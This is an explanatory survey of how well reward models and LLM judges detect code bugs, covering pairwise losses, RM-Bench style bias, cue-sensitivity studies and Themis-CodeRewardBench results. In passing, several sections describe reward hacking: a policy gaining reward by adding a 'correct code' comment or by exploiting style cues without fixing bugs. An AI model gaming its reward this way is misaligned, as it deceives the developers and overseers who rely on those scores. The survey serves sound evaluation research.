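# How well reward models detect code bugs and logical errors, and what domain-specific judges add

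## What a reward model does and what it means for it to detect an error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to measure the answer's quality. Most reward models are language models themselves, adapted from the same kind of model that writes the answers. They became common with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a chatbot then trains on the predictions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses. A reward model can choose among several answers to a question, filter machine-written examples before another model learns from them, or supply the reward during reinforcement learning. The simplest way to choose is best-of-N,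 sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model being trained the policy, and it drifts towards whatever scores well.

Code can also be checked by running it. A unit test feeds the program an input and compares the output with the expected one, and a program that does what the task asked is functionally correct. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) explain in *Themis* why tests do not cover everything. Someone has to supply them, those written by language models are often brittle or wrong, and the code has to run on its own, whereas most real code depends on other code. Arguments in ordinary prose have no test suite at all. Developers therefore still use learned scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) mentions that DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, had a reward model for tasks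 that are hard to verify. If a reward model gives high scores to buggy code or flawed arguments, the policy learns to produce them.

### How a scalar reward model learns

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt with a label on the better one. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research writing, reports that language models of the GPT-4 class labeled the open datasets UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, while human raters labeled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Some pairs need no rater, such as those for mathematics problems, where a script can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

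The most common design is the scalar reward model, which outputs only a single number. Engineers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built one from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained it on human preference pairs.

At the start of training the number means nothing. It acquires a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. The probability that the better answer wins is σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

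`loss = −log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))`

Suppose the model scores the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 1.0. The gap is 1, the probability σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, using the natural log. If the two scores are swapped, the gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.269, and the loss rises to 1.313. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists the loss for four gaps, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

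| Score gap (better minus worse) | Probability that the better answer wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.0486 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.3133 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.3133 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.0486 |

Each pair pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability in the middle column. The strength is 0.95 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong and 0.05 for a pair that it already separates correctly by three points, so most of the push in training comes from pairs that the model still gets wrong.

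The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A model that gives a working program 9 and a broken one 8 has the same loss as a model that gives them −50 and −51. Training therefore sets no threshold between "right" and "wrong", and anyone who wants one has to choose it afterwards.

The formula does not include correctness either. The label only marks which answer was chosen, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the better answers from the worse ones in the data. If the better answer is also the longer one in 700 of 1,000 pairs, a model that uses only length reaches its lowest loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher, regardless of what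 either program does. This gets 70% of the labels right and takes far less computation than tracing a loop.

Real data do have such regularities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the ratings they gave and found that length was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other feature, after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the position of the answer. Reward models can rely on surface features more than people do, which is called style bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured an average correlation of +0.36 between a set of such features and the preferences of trained models, compared with −0.12 for human preferences.

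The same loss can still work for code. If each training pair contains one program that works and one that fails, correctness separates the two, though the model may still learn an easier cue that correlates with correctness. Alternatively, a model can be trained on single answers labeled right or wrong to predict the label. This is an outcome reward model, and unlike a score learned from pairs, its output can be read on its own as the probability that the answer is correct. A process reward model applies the same idea to each step of a solution.

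### Judges that write

A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or names a winner. An ordinary chatbot can do this with the right instructions, so the method is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge". One early and widely copied prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, instructs the model to compare two answers, explain its judgment briefly, ignore the answers' length and order, and finish by choosing A, B or a tie.

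Reasoning judges are generative judges that write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. For code, the chain might trace the variables through a sample input or include a fresh solution for comparison. In hybrid designs, the model writes a critique and a separate layer turns it into a number. The extra text makes each use slower and more expensive. It can also make training more expensive because, as *GRAM-R²* (2025) notes, teaching a model to reason about preferences requires labels with written reasons, and hiring people to write them is expensive.

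A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two. Scalar models are usually pointwise, and generative judges can work either way.

### Three tests of detection

Take a short Python function that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so `sum_to(4)` leaves out the 4 and returns 6 instead of 10. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. Changing the range to `range(1, n + 1)` fixes it.

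Suppose a generative judge scores both versions out of 10 and gives the repaired function 9 and the faulty one 8. (These scores, and the judge's remarks below, are invented.) The judge passes a ranking test, because the correct program scored higher. It fails a verdict test, in which it must decide whether a single program is correct, because 8 on its scale means "very likely correct". A diagnosis test requires it to identify the fault. It fails this too, because it says that the function does not handle negative values of n, which does not explain why `sum_to(4)` returns 6. Its one-point preference may have had nothing to do with the loop and may instead reflect, for example, a tidier explanation accompanying the repaired version.

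In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 16 programs for each of a set of competition problems and then graded its own work. One problem was to determine whether a string contains a run of exactly k identical characters with a different character on either side. Fourteen of the programs for this problem were correct. One of the two wrong ones had an off-by-one error: it checked the last character inside the run instead of the first one after it. When the model graded this program alone, it gave it 10 out of 10, the same score as the correct ones. When the model compared programs in pairs, both wrong programs ranked at the bottom.

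On another of their problems, 9 of the 12 wrong programs received full marks, while one of the correct programs received 3 out of 10. Side-by-side comparison can also fail. On a third problem, all 16 programs scored 10 when graded alone, and the pairwise tournament picked a wrong program and put the only correct one last. These cases, which Singh and colleagues chose as illustrations, show that a model can pass one test and fail another, but not how often this happens.

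*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often this happens. It contains 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. In the program-writing part, ten judges scored every program separately from 1 to 5. Depending on the judge, between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. Some of these ties are due to the coarse scale, but in each one the judge still failed to distinguish the working program from the broken one.

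Few evaluations explicitly ask a judge for both a verdict and a diagnosis. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on conversations between a user and an assistant, does so in one variant. The judge sees a single conversation, scores it out of 10, and reports whether it is flawed, which round is worst and what category the flaw belongs to. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored the good conversations more than 4 points above the flawed ones on average, but the difference was under 1 point for the three weakest judges. A pairwise contest omits this information because it records only the winner.

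A scalar reward model's scores are enough for the ranking test. To get a verdict from the model, someone must set a cutoff score. The model cannot provide a diagnosis, because a single score does not show which line of code is wrong. Verdict tests must include both correct and faulty answers, because otherwise a judge that rejected everything would look perfect.

### Reading pairwise accuracy

Most published figures come from ranking tests, which usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the judge ranks the better answer higher. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the early standard test for reward models, counted a win whenever the chosen answer outscored the rejected one by any margin. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave a correct explanation 4.48 and a copy that named the wrong physical effect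 4.47, which counts as a win. It gave a longer answer with the same mistake 4.66, so the correct explanation lost that comparison.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. A result well below that means the judge's scores respond to some feature that tends to accompany the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues report 46.6% accuracy for leading reward models when the incorrect answer had the more attractive style. But small departures from 50% mean little on small tests. Their benchmark has 228 code problems, and on 228 independent pairs, guessing would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests.

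Ties can also lower measured accuracy, because they count as failures if the correct answer has to score strictly higher. Jiang and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as a pointwise judge. It scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and both the same in the rest. Strict counting puts its accuracy below chance, mostly because of the ties. When it scored the two programs differently, it was right 86% of the time.

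A pairwise judge's choice can depend on the order of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer will score 50% if the correct one comes first half the time, so its accuracy looks the same as guessing. Jiang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For some judges, accuracy differed by as much as 14 percentage points between the two orders.

### What "domain-specific" can mean

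A general reward model learns from preferences over many kinds of requests, only some of which involve code or mathematics. A domain-specific judge is built for a particular kind of task, but people use the term for quite different designs.

The term "code reward model" often refers to the model's training data. AceCodeRM is a scalar model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad code. Paul and colleagues assembled more than 350,000 code preferences for their Themis models, covering security, readability, speed and memory use as well as functional correctness. A code reward model may therefore have learned to score much more than whether programs work.

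It can also refer to the instructions. The same language model becomes a different judge when it is given a rubric, a written list of things to check. RM-R1, a reasoning judge, writes its own rubric for each case. How the judge applies the rubric matters a lot. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well judges predict which of two coding answers people prefer. A judge with no rubric was right about 60% of the time. One method derived criteria and reached 55.0% at best when the judge scored each answer separately, but 61.8% when it applied the criteria to both answers together. These figures measure agreement with human preference, not how many bugs the judge caught.

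A judge that can run the program, or that receives test results, has evidence it could not get from reading the code. If its accuracy goes up, the improvement may come from the tests rather than from any skill at reading code.

Finally, a judge can be specific to a domain through its place in a larger system. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports and rewards them with a weighted sum of four scores. The score from a language model that checks the report against a rubric has a weight of 0.5, format and citations have 0.2 each, and the use of search has 0.1. If all four scores run from 0 to 1, a report that fails every rubric item can still get a total of 0.5. The policy trains on the total, so the other scores can offset the penalty for an error that the rubric judge catches.

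## Whether reward models follow correctness or style

Many early benchmarks could not show whether a reward model followed correctness or style. Their better answers came from a strong language model and their worse ones from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the strong model's style. RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2024), which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, varies correctness and style separately.

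### How RM-Bench works

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers in each code or mathematics pair. It attempted 984 short programming tasks several times each, and unit tests sorted the attempts into correct and incorrect. Liu and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect attempt per task and dropped tasks that lacked either, which left 228. They built 529 mathematics pairs in the same way, checking attempts against known answers instead of running tests.

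One task asks for a Python function, `closest_integer`, that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer calls Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and so turns 14.5 into 14. The correct answer handles halves separately. The two programs differ only on numbers ending in .5. The task description includes 14.5 as an example, so a careful reader could find the bug by checking it.

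GPT-4o normally writes detailed answers with Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and lists. To vary the style, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown from each answer to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that version to make a concise one. Each task therefore has three correct and three wrong answers, and pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons.

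Suppose a reward model gives the six answers to one task these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Wrong answer | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The nine comparisons form a 3×3 matrix. A cell is a win if the correct answer has the higher score.

| | Wrong, concise (3.5) | Wrong, detailed (5.0) | Wrong, Markdown (6.0) |
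|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise (4.0)** | win | loss | loss |
| **Correct, detailed (5.5)** | win | win | loss |
| **Correct, Markdown (6.5)** | win | win | win |

Normal accuracy comes from the diagonal, where both answers have the same style, and is 3 out of 3 here. Easy accuracy comes from the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style, and is also 3 out of 3. Hard accuracy comes from the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style, and is 0 out of 3. The three average 67%.

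This reward model detects the error, because it scores the correct answer half a point higher in every style. But it also adds 1.5 points for detail and another point for Markdown, so a wrong answer in a more elaborate style outscores a correct one in a plainer style. In the real benchmark, each cell holds the percentage of tasks on which the correct answer scores higher.

### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, a figure raised largely by its 95.7% on safety. It scored 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, and on the hard pairs those scores fell to 28.4% and 30.7%.

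The Skywork model chose the wrong program in 69% of the hard pairs, where the wrong program had the richer style. Guessing would give about 50%, so guessing alone doesn't explain the result. When the same programs were compared in matching styles, the model chose the correct one 56.9% of the time, so it no longer preferred the wrong program.

The easy pairs provide a check on this explanation, because each hard comparison has an easy counterpart with the styles swapped. One hard comparison, for example, is between a concise correct answer and a wrong one with Markdown. A reward model that responds only to style and picks the Markdown version 70% of the time will score 30% on this comparison and 70% on its easy counterpart. For any model that ignores correctness, easy and hard accuracy should therefore add up to about 100%, however strongly it prefers a style, and normal accuracy should be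 about 50%. A sum above 100% means that correctness had some influence.

The table applies this check to the code scores of four of the models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy plus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 83.9 | 50.6 | 15.5 | 99 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 107 |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1 | 48.7 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 107 |
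| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 | 118 |

The Tulu model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Its code scores nearly match those of a model that responds only to style. The Skywork model does slightly better, but the 45-point difference between its easy and hard scores is much larger than the influence of correctness.

The Mistral model had the highest hard accuracy on code of the models tested, but this does not make it the best at finding bugs. It scored lower on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, which means it preferred plainer answers. This preference raised its hard score because the wrong answer in every hard pair is the fancier one. High hard accuracy is good evidence of bug detection only if normal and easy accuracy are also high.

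A reward model can also resist style in one subject but not in another. InternLM2-7B-Reward had the best mathematics average, scoring 75.5% on easy pairs, 71.6% on normal pairs and 67.0% on hard pairs, but on code it scored 76.3%, 50.0% and 22.8%.

### Separate scores for correctness and verbosity

One proposed remedy is to train a reward model to output several scores, including one for length, so that length does not affect the correctness score. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward works this way. Liu and colleagues plotted its correctness score against its verbosity score for the concise and the detailed answers. If the separation had worked, correct answers would have had higher correctness scores than wrong ones at both lengths.

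This happened only in the safety part, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In code and mathematics, the points for correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The plot alone is weak evidence, because scores can vary from task to task, and the two groups could overlap even if the correct answer scored higher within every pair. But the pairwise results support it, since the highest normal accuracy on code in the comparison was Nemotron's 60.5%. A model output labeled "correctness" does not necessarily measure whether a program works.

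### Limits of the benchmark

The code part is small, and most real bugs occur in programs much larger than a rounding function. GPT-4o wrote all the code answers, so they contain only the kinds of errors that one 2024 model made.

GPT-4o also did the rewriting, and it sometimes changed more than the style. In the rounding task, both detailed versions of the wrong answer falsely state that Python's `round` rounds halves away from zero, which is a useful clue for a judge. The concise version omits this statement, so it differs from the detailed versions in evidence as well as length.

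The styles also differ much less in length in code than in chat. The concise correct answers in the code part average 503 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 664 for the versions with Markdown. In chat, the averages are 40 and 423. The 45-point difference on code is more striking because a fairly modest change in presentation produced it.

The only style features RM-Bench varies are length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tulu reward model strongly preferred answers that gave code without explanation, a bias the benchmark does not test.

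Hard pairs may also be less common in practice than in the benchmark, because candidates written by one model, as in best-of-N, tend to share a style. Liu and colleagues therefore used normal accuracy for code when they compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained on them. Across code, mathematics and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench (p = 0.51). Both figures come from a few models of one family, so they are only tentative support for RM-Bench.

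### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best reward models now do much better on RM-Bench. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reproduce scores for Skywork-Reward-V2, the successor to the series that led in 2024. Its strongest version was trained on 40 million preference pairs and scored 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal pairs and 93.5% on hard ones. Like the 2024 leader, it has 8 billion parameters and is based on a Llama 3.1 model, so the improvement did not come from a larger model.

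These figures are plain averages of the four subjects. Even if the strongest model scored 100% on chat, mathematics and safety, it would need about 74% on code to average 93.5%. Its hard accuracy on code is therefore at least about 74%, compared with 30.7% for the leader in 2024.

The same calculation gives no useful lower bound on code accuracy for weaker models. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 based on Qwen3-8B scored 70.1% on hard pairs. It could have reached that average with 95% on safety, 75% on chat, 70% on mathematics and only 40% on code. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.8% on hard pairs.

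New models trained on older data still show the old pattern. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. On code, it scored 73.0% on easy pairs, 52.2% on normal pairs and 29.1% on hard ones. They then tried to remove its style bias without adding data. For each training pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. From these estimates, they chose new weights that should make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and trained the model again with those weights.

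Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat and from 21.4% to 35.2% in mathematics, but only from 29.1% to 29.4% in code. A second version of the method set separate targets for each subject and pushed hardest on code. It raised hard accuracy on code to 31.2%, a gain of 2.1 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the true effect may be zero.

The method failed on code even though it used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, which should have made a gain on RM-Bench easier to get. Part of the reason may be that the model could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. With style matched, it was right only 52% of the time, so removing the style bias completely would have raised hard accuracy no higher than about that level, and the method did not achieve even that. In the first version, the weights were most strongly related to differences in length, and the code answers in RM-Bench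 differ much less in length than the chat answers.

Both explanations for the rising scores are partly right. On RM-Bench, the strongest model has closed most of the gap between easy and hard pairs. Its average is also 96.0%, which leaves little room to rank the leading models. The benchmark still separates weaker models, and researchers still use it. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare judges trained on mathematics, code or safety alone with judges trained on a mixture.

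*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench scores as close to saturation and calls RM-Bench an effective alternative. A result from Su and colleagues suggests that a model can score high on RewardBench's code part without training on code. Their 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 86.8% on that part before any training as a judge. Training it to judge mathematics raised the score to 91.6%, and further training on code added less than two points.

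### Superficial cues inside code

RM-Bench changes the text around the code more than the code itself. Other researchers have edited the programs, adding comments or changing names without changing what they do. They tested generative judges rather than scalar reward models, and their results show that generative judges have the weakness too.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, with one correct and one wrong program for each, and removed all comments. Six language models then judged each program on its own as correct or incorrect. The researchers repeated the test after adding one of six cues:

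- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- comments that misdescribe the task
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

The first and fourth of these had the largest effects. The table gives results for Python. Each cell lists the judge's accuracy on correct programs, then its accuracy on wrong ones.

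| Judge | No cue | "Correct code" | Misdescribed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 63.1 | 92.2 / 51.0 | 60.5 / 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 63.5 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 68.8 / 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 80.7 | 82.8 / 65.3 | 48.7 / 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 83.5 | 83.3 / 58.1 | 24.5 / 93.0 |

Adding a comment with the words "correct code" made every judge accept more programs, both correct and wrong. Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate rose from 49% to 83% for correct programs and from 17% to 42% for wrong ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups rose from 66% to 71%, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs. For the other three judges, the average changed by less than three points. The comment mostly changed how readily the judges accepted a program, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

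The shift matters more when the verdict is used as a reward, because a policy that learned to write "correct code" above every program would receive higher rewards without fixing any bugs.

Claims about the author had smaller and less consistent effects. A hint of expertise changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than five points in the four languages with detailed results. A remark such as "I'm new to coding" affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet more, lowering its accuracy on correct programs by 9 to 19 points.

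Variable names and program length also affected the judgments. With random 24-letter variable names, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly rejected 51.8% of the wrong Python programs, down from 63.5%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the judges. But when Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions, making the wrong programs more than five times as long, Gemini's accuracy on wrong programs fell to 46.7%, while its accuracy on correct ones rose from 79.7% to 89.3%. Gemini favored the longer programs, whether or not they were correct.

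Larger models were not less affected by misleading cues. Comments that misdescribed the task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points, compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o mini. Telling Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the average effect of the cues, especially on wrong programs, but its accuracy on programs without any cue fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) notes that reasoning models judge code better than other models, and gives this as a reason to remeasure older effects. It cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 test in which 12 current models reviewed correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. In the contest programs,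 GPT-4o had accepted about 40% of the wrong ones even with no cue. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that false alarms are now a bigger problem than missed bugs for some current judges. For those judges, a comment that makes rejection more likely could do more harm than one that makes acceptance more likely.

Cues outside the code can also affect a judge's decision. The prompt may name the model that wrote each program, or describe one program as a refined version. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested 12 kinds of cue by changing only the judge's instructions. Their judges compared two candidates in code generation, code repair and test writing. Accuracy rose when a cue favored the correct candidate and often fell sharply when it favored the wrong one. Irrelevant text sometimes lowered accuracy too. On the test-writing task, a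 distraction in the prompt reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. An evaluation in which such cues happen to favor the correct answers would therefore overstate how well the judge assesses code.

### What developers prefer

The tests so far use correctness as the standard, but many reward models learn from people's choices, and developers also choose code for other reasons. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with choices that developers made while working in three settings: code completion in an editor, requested edits to existing code, and programming questions in a chat. It used about 500 pairs from each setting.

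The judges agreed with the developers only slightly more often than chance. Counting only the verdicts that stayed the same when the two candidates swapped places, the best judge in each setting agreed with the developer 68.1% of the time for completions, 67.4% for chat and 56.1% for edits. In a sample of 30 pairs per setting, the majority vote of human annotators matched the original developer's choice in 25 pairs for completions, 21 for chat and 20 for edits. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that even an ideal judge would fall well short of 100% agreement.

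To find out why the judges and developers differed, Mittal and colleagues listed qualities such as clarity, error handling and functional fit. A language model marked which candidate in each pair was better on each quality. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's choices, and compared how much weight each quality received.

In chat, the judges showed the familiar style bias. They gave more weight to explanation than the developers did, and tended to prefer longer explanations where people preferred shorter ones. In code completion, by contrast, the judges gave more weight than the developers to whether the code was functionally and logically sound, and less to whether it was explicit and clear.

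One task was to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. One completion handled every day in a single loop. The other wrote out the first day's result separately and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the second completion, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the first. The language model that marked the qualities had rated the first completion higher for function and the second higher for clarity.

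Disagreement with developers is therefore not always a fault in a judge meant to find bugs. A judge that gives more weight to function than developers do may agree with them less often but detect bugs better. The function scores came from a language model rather than from running the code, so the study does not show how often developers chose a program that failed.

One small reward model, GRM-Gemma-2B, was tested in both this study and RM-Bench. In this study, it agreed with developers on 60.8% of 500 pairs of code completions, more than chance would explain. On RM-Bench's style-matched code pairs, it scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. The two tests use different programs, but the results show that a reward model can partly predict which code developers will choose even when it cannot tell working functions from broken ones on a basic test.

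## General and code-trained reward models on the same bugs

In May 2026, Paul and colleagues published Themis-CodeRewardBench and used it to compare general, mathematics and code reward models on the same pairs of programs. The benchmark has 8,866 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. In 4,778 of them, about 20 times the number in RM-Bench's code part, the two programs differ in functional correctness. In the rest, one program is faster, uses less memory, is easier to read or is more secure. They tested 45 existing reward models and six of their own, called Themis-RM, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

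The two best-known code reward models are AceCodeRM and CodeScaler. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), a study of code generation, lists both among the code reward models that anyone could download in September 2026, and notes that most such models score only finished programs.

### Where the pairs come from

The correctness pairs come from six sources, including HumanEvalPack, for which people inserted bugs by hand into correct solutions to short tasks. DebugEval supplies buggy and fixed solutions to problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site, and MDEval supplies human-annotated bugs modeled on code from GitHub. RunBugRun, which makes up half of the correctness pairs, contains failing and repaired submissions to two programming contest sites. MBPPPlusFix-Hard, a very small set, contains programs that pass most but not all of their tests.

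The sixth source is new and consists of bug-fix commits. A commit is a recorded change to a project's files, so a bug-fix commit provides both a faulty and a repaired version of a file. Paul and colleagues searched public GitHub records for commits that changed a single file, had been merged into reasonably active projects and were never reverted. Classifiers trained on search terms such as "edge case" and "fix null" identified likely bug fixes, and several language models then had to agree that each change improved how the code worked.

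Such a pair has no task description, so a language model wrote one from the two versions. It was told to write a task that was equally likely to lead a developer to either version. The description therefore should not reveal the bug, and the reward model has to find it in the code. No one ran tests on these pairs. The label means that developers accepted the change and language models judged it an improvement.

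### Which bugs reward models miss

Themis-RM-32B ranked 94.3% of the correctness pairs correctly, compared with 87% to 89% for the best general models. It got 274 pairs wrong, while Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the best general model, got 537 wrong. At the low end, two 27-billion-parameter models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored 53.9% and 56.7%, not much better than guessing.

Some generative judges scored even lower, including LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model, at 39.1%. Paul and colleagues attribute such results partly to the scores these judges write out, which are too coarse to distinguish between two similar programs.

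The overall figures hide large differences between sources.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Nemotron-70B (general) | Skywork-V2-8B (general) | AceMath-72B (mathematics) | AceCodeRM-32B (code) | CodeScaler-8B (code) | Themis-RM-32B (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs inserted by hand | 628 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| LeetCode solutions | 724 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
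| Annotated bugs (MDEval) | 134 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 90.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Contest submissions | 2,430 | 88.1 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 70.6 | 85.6 | 92.0 |
| GitHub commits | 825 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 58.1 | 43.2 | 75.9 | 93.2 |
| Partly correct programs | 37 | 56.8 | 37.8 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 43.2 | 89.2 |
| All correctness pairs | 4,778 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 84.8 | 73.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |

These models correctly rank nearly all pairs with hand-inserted bugs. Even the smallest Skywork-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 94% of them right. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 94.6%, which is surprising because it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, on RM-Bench's style-matched code pairs.

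One possible reason is that the mistakes came from different sources. When a person inserts a bug into a well-known solution, a language model may notice that the code differs from the familiar version without working out what the program does. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both programs, and it made its mistakes naturally while writing the code. The results on the partly correct programs fit this explanation, since InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked only 12 of those 37 pairs correctly.

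That set is too small to support firm conclusions on its own. Guessing could score anywhere from about 34% to 66% on it, and one of the two weak Gemma models got 29 of the 37 pairs right. It does suggest that most general models have trouble with programs that nearly work, the kind a competent policy produces most often.

The commit pairs are firmer evidence because there are 825 of them. Most general models score 10 to 20 points lower on the commits than on the contest submissions. Files from real projects are longer than contest solutions and often depend on other files that the reward model isn't given. The contrast is clearest for the mathematics model AceMath-72B, which ranked contest submissions about as well as the general models did but scored only 58.1% on commits. Skill at checking mathematics seems to carry over to self-contained algorithms but not to ordinary software.

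### Code training on top of a general reward model

CodeScaler-8B and Skywork-V2-8B have nearly the same correctness scores, 87.4% and 87.3%. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the finished Skywork reward model further on code, so the two scores compare the same reward model before and after code training.

The starting model is a general reward model. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and language models together curated 26 million of the 40 million preference pairs in its data mixture. Zhu and colleagues added 52,574 pairs of programs. They trained a separate language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to solve contest problems and saved its attempts during training. They then paired attempts that passed every test, as the better programs, with attempts that failed at least one, as the worse. They also added pairs, about 30% of the data, in which the worse program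 was written for a different problem.

This training hardly changed accuracy on ordinary pairs but had a large effect on pairs whose surface had been altered. The altered pairs come from Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, mainly a study of how to train judges that reason. They took correct and incorrect solutions to contest problems and made the wrong program look better or the correct one look worse, using changes known to mislead language-model judges. The table gives both models' accuracy at three sizes, with the altered-pair figures averaged over C++, Java and Python.

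| Size | Ordinary pairs, before | Ordinary pairs, after | Altered pairs, before | Altered pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 87.3 | 87.4 | 57.1 | 73.5 |
| 4B | 86.4 | 85.6 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| 1.7B | 82.4 | 80.8 | 51.2 | 62.9 |

The gain on altered pairs was 12 to 16 points at every size, but the two smaller models got slightly worse on ordinary pairs. Code training seems to have made the scores depend more on what the program does and less on how it looks. This may be because one model wrote both programs in most training pairs, which left fewer differences in style for the reward model to use.

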